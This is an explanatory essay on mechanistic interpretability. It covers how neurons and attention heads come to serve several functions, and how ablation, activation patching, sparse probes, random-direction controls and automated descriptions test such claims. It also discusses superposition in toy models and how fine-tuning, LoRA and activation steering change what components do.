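# How neural network components serve several functions, and how fine-tuning and activation steering change what they do

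## Neurons, attention heads, features, and ways of changing them

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights and often numbering in the billions, until the outputs are good. Engineers don't assign jobs to the individual parts, so any division of labour among them is a by-product of training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this division of labour from the weights and the network's internal values. One of its older findings is that a single neuron or attention head often takes part in several jobs with no obvious connection to each other.

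People also change networks after training, through fine-tuning or activation steering. Fine-tuning trains the network further, which changes its weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the network's internal state while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods can change what a component does. A component is any part that the architecture defines, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Its function includes both what it responds to and what its output causes later in the network. Either can change without the other, so they need separate tests.

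### One token through a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for inspecting such models.

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and follow its last token, "in". The model looks up a vector for that token, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and of tens of thousands in some large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (with a normalisation step left out):

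h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention part and MLP is its feed-forward part. Each step only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Rome" should get the highest one.

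The feed-forward part consists of neurons, each with a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. A neuron takes the dot product of w_in with the stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies w_out by its activation and adds the product to the stream. So a neuron always writes along the same line, and its input changes only the amount.

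What a neuron detects does not determine what it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose input weights, w_in, detect the state in which the model is about to predict the word "review". The neuron strengthens that prediction if its output vector, w_out, points the same way as w_in (a cosine near 1), weakens it if w_out points the opposite way (near −1), and writes something different if the cosine is near 0. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two input readings together. This makes a neuron's response harder to describe, but it still has one output vector.

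A neuron works on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a head's computation separates into two parts. The query-key part compares a vector from the current position (the query) with vectors from that position and every earlier one (the keys), and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The output-value part is a matrix applied to the vectors at those positions, and it determines what information the head copies into the current position's residual stream. For instance, at the word "in", a head might put most of its weight on the last token of "Colosseum" earlier in the text and copy over information about the landmark.

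The split can cause errors when one head serves two phrases. For example, a small model might have to learn that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". One head can handle both. Its query-key part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its output-value part then raises the scores for "mind" and "bay". But which words the head promotes depends only on the word it attends to, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

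### Features and the cat-and-car neuron

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a landmark". Networks often represent a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all the values that a layer can take. The dot product of the layer's activations with this direction measures how strongly the feature is present. In the simplest case the direction coincides with a single neuron, which is then easy to describe, but often the direction combines several neurons.

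The best-known early case is a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that this neuron, which they label 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether all three share a shape, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. This produced the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Such neurons make a network much harder to understand, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

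The same network also had a clean car detector in one layer, which responded to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly served as dog detectors. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, a term that now means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the others that are active at the same time.

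In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with features they had chosen. They wrote that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that even feature directions with no overlap produce polysemantic neurons if those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

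### Ablation and activation patching

Observing that a neuron responds to cats shows a correlation. To learn what the neuron's output causes, a researcher has to change that output and observe the effects.

Ablation is a blunt way to change a component, because it removes everything the component carries. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If the model fails on "The Colosseum is in" after an ablation, the cause could be lost information about the landmark, the language, or the fact that the sentence asks for a place.

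Activation patching narrows this down. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt that differs in one respect, "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the source run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the output. Lincroft and colleagues changed the prediction from Rome to Paris by copying a single activation, the one at the word "Tower" in layer 20, into the Colosseum run. Reading an activation is a different measurement from testing its effect. When they put the same activation directly through the model's final matrix, skipping the later layers, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

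The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, replacing the landmark with the Louvre traces the components that handle the landmark, using an Italian version of the sentence traces those that handle the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces those that select which fact to recall. Each experiment can only reveal functions that depend on the difference between its two prompts, so a head that handles both landmarks and language would appear to handle only landmarks in the Louvre experiment.

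The direction of patching also affects what an experiment shows. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Together, the head and neuron form a circuit, a set of components and connections that produce a given behaviour. If activations from a run on random words are patched into the "Nobel Peace" run, disturbing either component breaks the answer, so both are necessary. If activations are patched from the "Nobel Peace" run into the random one, only the neuron restores "Prize", because the head's output has no effect on the answer unless "Peace" is also present. A paper that shows a component is necessary has therefore not shown that it is sufficient, or vice versa.

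Redundancy can make the necessity test underestimate a component's importance. In some models, ablating an important head activates a normally idle backup head that does the same work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was.

The metric used to judge a patch can also mislead. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started, so Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. But a patch that merely damages the model can increase this difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which looks like an improvement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested models of up to 6 billion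 parameters and found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input could change the conclusion.

### Responding, causing, and doing one general job

People who write that a component "does several things" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Saying that a component serves several functions may mean that it responds to several things. The pictures of cats and cars support that claim, but they don't show whether later layers use the response to cars. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature can fit its verbal description well even if the network doesn't use it.

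Saying that a neuron serves several functions may also mean that it causes several behaviours, which has to be tested by intervening on the neuron and checking each behaviour separately. A neuron has only one output vector, so any variety in its effects has to come from later components that read the vector in different contexts. A neuron could therefore respond to one narrow property and still affect several behaviours, or respond to ten properties and affect only one behaviour. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it influence the behaviour that belongs to each. Olah and colleagues had required only the responses, so the evidence behind the word "polysemantic" can differ considerably between papers.

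Ablating a component may also harm several tasks because the component does one general job that they all use. Copying is the clearest candidate. Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree. When such a head attends to a token, it makes that token more likely to come next. This helps the model repeat a name in a story or a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language, so ablating the head makes the model worse at both. Someone who saw only the list of damaged tasks would credit the head with two functions, even though one rule covers both.

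I would not rely heavily on the copying heads as evidence about large models, though. They come from toy models with no feed-forward layers, and they were counted using a statistic that its inventors call imperfect. A vague enough description will also make any collection of responses look like "one job". A claim of generality becomes convincing when the proposed rule correctly predicts what the component does on a task that wasn't used to form the rule.

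### Fine-tuning and steering

A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably answer requests. Fine-tuning then trains the model on far less, more selectively chosen data, usually in several stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with good answers and train it to predict the answers token by token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, usually while keeping the model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Developers score these with a second model that imitates human judgements or with an automatic check, such as running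 code against its tests, and train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may repeat, reorder or skip these stages. They also save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers compare the same component before and after training.

Comparing a neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning can miss a change in its behavior. Fine-tuning can alter the neuron's own input and output weights, which changes its function directly. It can also alter only earlier layers, in which case the neuron behaves differently because it receives different input, even though its own weights are the same.

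Adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers train low-rank adapters instead (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). Training leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has a B of 4,096 by 8 and an A of 8 by 4,096, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions, which gives investigators a compact object to study. It can still have a large effect on behaviour, because every later layer receives the altered output.

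Steering changes a model's activations without changing its weights. A researcher makes a steering vector, often from the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, and adds some multiple of it to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Removing the vector restores the original model. Later neurons keep their input and output weights, and later heads keep their query-key and output-value parts, but they receive different input. As a result, some neurons become active that would have stayed at zero, and some heads attend to other positions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change how a component turns input into output.

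Activation steering and fine-tuning overlap. Adding one fixed vector at every position has the same effect as changing the constant term in a feed-forward layer's output, which fine-tuning could also do. A steering vector also affects any later component whose input weights overlap with it, whatever other functions that component has and whether or not the vector's designer had it in mind. This is one way steering can cause off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour.

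## Testing whether a neuron serves several functions

In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for the word "blue" would activate strongly at that word and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Showing that a neuron serves several functions requires evidence of both the activation pattern and the effect on output for each function.

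A full test has five steps:

1. Run the model on text from several unrelated sources, such as novels, encyclopaedia articles, code and forum questions, and record the neuron's activation at every token. Draw examples from the whole range of activations, including the weak ones.
2. Using half of the examples, write a description of each kind of text that activates the neuron.
3. Use the descriptions to predict where the neuron will be active in the other half, and in a source that played no part in step 2.
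4. Repeat the exercise with random directions in the same layer. A random direction is a list of random weights, one per neuron, and its "activation" is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The people looking for patterns should not know which examples belong to the real neuron.
5. Ablate the neuron, then amplify it, and measure the output on text for each proposed function and on unrelated text. Do the same to other neurons in the layer for comparison.

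The common shortcut is to read the few examples with the highest activations and stop there.

### Top examples and the random-direction control

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the shortcut can be badly misleading. It examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early transformer language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that described historical events and opened with a date. Among sentences from novels, it was most active on those in which characters pulled things out of pockets and bags.

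The researchers then showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%).

Random directions did as well as neurons, and both looked far more meaningful than random sentences. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences therefore hardly changes the odds that the neuron is a special unit of the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of these patterns to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of sentences that resemble each other. Each corpus fills a different region of the space, so the cluster at the far end of a given direction differs between corpora.

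This undermines claims that a neuron has several functions as much as claims that it has one. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but random directions, which no one would say have functions, showed the same shifting patterns. Different patterns in different corpora are therefore not enough to show that neuron 221, for example, has three functions.

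This result may not apply to neurons in feed-forward layers. The "neurons" in the BERT study were coordinates of the model's final-layer vector for a whole sentence. In a feed-forward layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when tracing how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, circuits built from feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the same layers' outputs. Feed-forward neurons may therefore do better than random directions even though BERT's coordinates did not, so researchers have to repeat the control in the layer they are studying.

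Sampling sentences from the whole activation range gives better evidence than looking only at the ten that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In a single corpus, chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. Between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs had such a trend in single corpora, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is far more than chance would produce across four corpora, so some directions do have a stable meaning, but most of the apparent meanings were specific to one corpus.

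### Searching for a function with sparse probes

A researcher with a function in mind can search for the neurons that track it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text from a layer's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the search returns the single neuron that best separates, say, French text from other text. The team probed for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

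Recall and precision measure the fit. Recall is the share of tokens with the property that are flagged by the probe, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the property. High recall with low precision means that the neuron is also active on tokens without the property. It may respond to a second, unrelated property, or the label may be too narrow. For example, one neuron in the largest model was active at every passive verb, but also at neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. It seems to respond to a grammatical category that doesn't match the textbook one.

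A neuron can also score well as a detector of one feature while responding to others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for titles of scientific papers, on a measure that combines precision and recall. But paper titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. The score was high because the test compared paper titles with random other tokens, which rarely include section titles. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting everything that activates the neuron and then measuring how much of it the description covers.

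The study's clearest polysemantic neurons came from a search for neurons that detect compound words. For 21 phrases such as "social security", the probes found many neurons that separated the phrase almost perfectly from text containing only one of its two words. On a wider corpus, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this neuron most strongly came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone reading only those examples would have concluded that it detects a German word fragment.

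Other neurons seemed to respond to only one pattern. One in the 1-billion-parameter model was active at the word "return" only in Go code. But Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron responds to nothing else. A phrase that occurs once in a hundred million tokens will appear about three times in a sample of 300 million, too rarely for any summary statistic to reveal it.

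### When two meanings share a word

Suppose a neuron is active at "bank" in a sentence about loans and again in a sentence about a river. A standard count records two unrelated concepts, finance and geography, but the neuron may be responding to a single property, the word "bank" regardless of its meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, measured how much of the overlap between concepts comes from shared words. Their two-by-two design compares pairs of sentences:

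| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (finance) | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (finance) and "lender" | "bank" (finance) and an unrelated word |

Researchers selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, using a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They ran the sentences through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and compared the feed-forward activations at the target word. In all nine models, activations were more similar when two sentences used the same word in different senses than when they used different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

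To put this on one scale, Ait Hou and Hwa compute a ratio R. The numerator is the similarity for "same word, different meaning" minus the similarity for "different word, same meaning". The denominator is the similarity when both match minus the similarity when neither does. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the effects of word and meaning add up, the word accounts for (1 + R)/2 of the denominator, which is about 87% in the first layer and 65% in the last.

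Much of this probably comes from the model's input. The vectors that GPT-2 looks up for each token, before any layer has run, already give an R of 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa take the slightly higher value in the first layer as a sign that the network amplifies the effect. But R is below 0.71 in every later layer, which fits the simpler explanation that the layers gradually replace information about the word with information about its meaning.

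For each neuron, they then divided the difference between its average activations for the two senses by the spread of those activations. They called a neuron "sense-selective" if the result was above 2 and "sense-blind" if it was below 0.5. When they ablated the neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank", the model became worse at predicting sentences about financial banks, but its predictions for sentences about river banks did not change. Ablating the sense-blind neurons, which a standard count would call polysemantic because both senses activate them, had almost no effect on predictions for either sense.

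The averages over 53 words are less clear. Ait Hou and Hwa measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity on that sense by 0.55, and ablating those for the other sense raised it by 2.62. But ablating the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity on the first sense by 0.64, a bigger change than the 0.55, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly distinguishable from noise.

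A neuron can also be "sense-blind" without responding to just one word, since a neuron that was active everywhere would qualify. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units. The latent is active for 232 of the ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be specific to any particular word, although Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form.

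Much of the overlap remains after accounting for shared words. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 43% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron had no word in common. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the polysemanticity scores of GPT-2's neurons, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons lost the label in layer 6, and 10.4% on average over all layers. The correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word, so the true share of mislabeled neurons may be higher. Shared words also can't explain the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven", because the two phrases have no word in common.

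### Changing the neuron's output

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a model uses a neuron, but a small effect in a large model doesn't rule a function out. Gurnee and colleagues set a French-detecting neuron to zero in models of different sizes. In the smallest model, prediction error on French text rose by 8%, while error on other languages barely changed. In the largest, error on French rose by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so any single neuron matters less in the largest, and other neurons may serve the same function.

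Ablation also doesn't reveal what the neuron outputs. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix quickly shows which tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are active at punctuation ending a sentence. As expected, these neurons raised the scores of most capitalised words and lowered those of most lower-case ones. The exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to predict web addresses, where a full stop comes before a lower-case name. This could be a second function of the same output vector, but to confirm it, someone would have to ablate the neurons and measure the damage on web addresses separately. The calculation also ignores the effect of every later layer, so it works poorly for neurons early in the network.

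Arora and colleagues changed a neuron's activation while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. One neuron in layer 23 had an automated description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. This is good evidence that the neuron serves one function, but showing that it serves a second would require a task unrelated to capitals.

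The same case study shows why a fitting description isn't enough to establish what a neuron does. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons for the Dallas question into six groups by their descriptions and scaled each group in turn. This changed the top answer for every group except the one whose descriptions concerned states.

Amplifying a neuron can also mislead, because a large enough increase in any neuron's activation will disturb the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by tuning each amplification until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount. They then compared the resulting text with text generated by amplifying random features to produce the same amount of change.

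### Automated descriptions

Nobody can label half a million neurons by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. They usually show the model a neuron's top examples, so the problems of relying on top examples remain.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested such descriptions against both the neuron's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of text, one written with the neuron amplified and two with random features amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

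For 2,560 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on top examples passed the input test about 86% of the time. Output scores were much lower, with even the best methods reaching only 45–50% on features from feed-forward layers, a group that includes both neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents. Descriptions based on the tokens a neuron promotes generally did better on the output test and worse on the input test, and combining both kinds of information worked best. For example, sentences about business competition activated one feature, which promoted the idea of war. Together these make sense as "trade war" or "bidding war", but either half alone would mislead, and someone who saw the halves separately might count two functions.

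A high score on the input test shows that a description is right about something the neuron responds to, but not whether the neuron does anything else. For example, the description "French text" would easily pass for a neuron that responds to both French and Go code, because French sentences activate the neuron and the neutral sentences are unlikely to contain any Go.

Some newer tools allow for a neuron having several functions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that writes several descriptions per neuron and scores how distinct they are. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's activating examples by meaning, describes each group, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. These descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in one pass. Both methods mainly improve descriptions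 of what a neuron responds to, so researchers still need to test its effect on the model's output separately.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) combines the tokens that activate a neuron with those it promotes or suppresses. However, it tells the describing model to write one or two sentences and lets it ignore tokens that don't form a coherent set. This removes noise but could also remove traces of a second function.

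Tools that count functions also need a baseline, because a clustering method will find groups in almost anything. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) calibrates its score against a null baseline in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and adds causal interventions. Language-model studies would benefit from the same approach.

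### A checklist for claims that a neuron is polysemantic

- Is the "neuron" a feed-forward neuron, or a coordinate of the residual stream? Results for one may not hold for the other.
- Did the examples come from several corpora and from the whole activation range? If they are all top examples from one corpus, the claim has little support.
- Did random directions in the same layer go through the same procedure, with annotators who didn't know which was which? The neuron should show clearer or more stable patterns than they do.
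- Do the supposedly unrelated examples share a word or part of a word? If so, try synonyms, and try the same word in another sense.
- Could one broader property cover all the examples? Write it down and test it on new text before counting two functions.
- How much of the neuron's total activation do the descriptions explain? A large unexplained remainder means that the list of functions is incomplete.
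- Did anyone ablate or amplify the neuron and measure each function separately, with random neurons for comparison? Without this, the most the evidence can support is that the neuron responds to several properties.
- If ablation had little effect, how large was the model, and could other neurons have filled in?

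## Telling superposition from other causes of mixed neurons

Even if a neuron passes every test in the checklist, we may still not know why it has two functions. The reason matters for breaking the network into single-function units. If a layer has only a few features and they sit at an angle to its neurons, a change of coordinates separates them completely. If the layer has more features than dimensions, no change of coordinates can do this, because a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

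### Two features in one dimension

The standard model of superposition treats a layer's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f holds the values of d features on one input, the columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to w_d, and h is the vector of m activations. The dot product of h with w_i gives an estimate of f_i. If the directions have length 1, this estimate equals f_i plus interference, an error to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its direction's overlap with w_i. The same overlap is one proposed cause of unintended effects in fine-tuning.

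The smallest example has two non-negative features in one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A reader with a ReLU estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h):

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The estimates are wrong only when both features are active. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 1%, so the estimates are exact on the other 99%. Shi and colleagues compare this with keeping f₁ and dropping f₂. For features that are either 0 or 1, the expected squared error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it, and sharing has the lower error whenever each feature is active on less than half of inputs.

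The capacity of a feature measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. In the example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Capacity depends only on the directions, so it would still be 1/2 even if both features were active on 90% of inputs and the reader usually failed.

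A linear reader does much worse. It can only multiply h by one constant and add another, so f₂ affects its estimate of f₁ as strongly as f₁ does, with the opposite sign. For features that are 0 or 1 and active 10% of the time, the best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.1 + h/2. This gives 0.6 when only f₁ is active, and −0.4 when only f₂ is active and the right answer is 0. The ReLU removes such negative values. Shi and colleagues calculate that the linear reader explains half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU reader explains 89% at this level of activity and approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

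A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. The number of features a layer can hold also depends on the decoder used to read them, so claims about that number should specify the decoder. If k features can be active at once, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k² for a single linear map to read every combination. For a decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the activation vector h, a width roughly proportional to k is enough.

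Sometimes no decoder can recover which features were active. For example, if three features are represented by directions 120° apart in a plane, a ReLU decoder can recover any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, they cancel to h = 0, the same activations as when none are active.

### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone produces such arrangements. Their toy networks compress n features into m dimensions and rebuild them as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b is a list of learned constants. Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the loss weights errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

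With 20 features and 5 dimensions, networks trained on dense data represented the five most important features in a dimension each and left out the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the less important ones started to share dimensions, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more crowded arrangements. Networks without the ReLU always represented five features and left out the rest. With two features and one dimension, the best solution changes abruptly from one arrangement to another as sparsity or importance crosses a threshold.

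In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at particular fractions, including 1/2 for features arranged in opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regular geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model, where all features are equally common and independent.

Real features are correlated, which affects how networks arrange them. Toy networks put features that occur together at right angles if there are enough dimensions, and otherwise close together. Elhage and colleagues found that these networks merge correlated features into one when dimensions are very scarce. Features that rarely occur together tend to share a dimension. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to encode which words appear in passages of internet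 text. They found clusters of related words and circular arrangements, especially with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In such cases, overlap between correlated features can help the network reconstruct them. So if the directions for "goal" and "referee" overlap, that doesn't show that the network had too few dimensions.

These results concern directions, and we can infer little about neurons from them. The compressed layer in the toy network has no nonlinear function of its own, so rotating it and the weights around it doesn't change the network's output, and its individual coordinates have no special status. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, features began to align with neurons. On dense data, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity increased, more neurons represented several, and some networks had both kinds.

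### Storing features and computing with them

Rebuilding the input only requires storage. To test whether a network can also compute with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. The simple method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse, the networks shared neurons between inputs and handled more than 20.

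Many of the shared neurons had one large input weight and several small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from one feature, and the other features appear only among its weaker activations. If neurons in language models work the same way, this is another reason not to rely on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

The sharing was sometimes uneven. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to the first output but also an error of 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, so it adds the correct 1 to the second output and an error of only 0.25 to the first. Another neuron lowers the second output whenever the first feature would cause the larger error, and the ReLU on the output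 sets the resulting negative value to zero.

A network needs much more width to compute many features than to store them. If only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) of a much lower limit for computing pairwise ANDs, outputs that are true when two given inputs are both true. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs can have at most about m²/log m outputs, so doubling its width raises the limit about fourfold. A network built for one particular function may need less width.

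A combination of features can be readable from a layer even if training didn't build a circuit for it. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that suitable random networks already make the AND of every pair of features readable. A probe for text that is both in French and about law therefore needs a random network as a control.

Whether training produces computation in superposition can depend on details of the task. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features and got a lower error than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the training target had accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. On the task without mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained with squared error handles half the features and drops the rest. Training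 with the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, does make features share neurons. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

### Features at an angle to the neurons

If two features in two dimensions each lie along their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45° gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). On the input where the one-dimensional code failed, f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0.5, the first neuron's activation is 0.71 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21 and the second's is 0.71 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.92. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But w₁ · w₂ = 0, each feature has a capacity of 1, and a linear reader recovers f₁ as 0.71 × (0.21 + 0.92) =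 0.8 and f₂ as 0.71 × (0.92 − 0.21) = 0.5.

Such rotation is expected in the residual stream, but less so in feed-forward layers, where the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with neurons. But the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this effect is weak for features that rarely occur together, so other influences in training can outweigh it.

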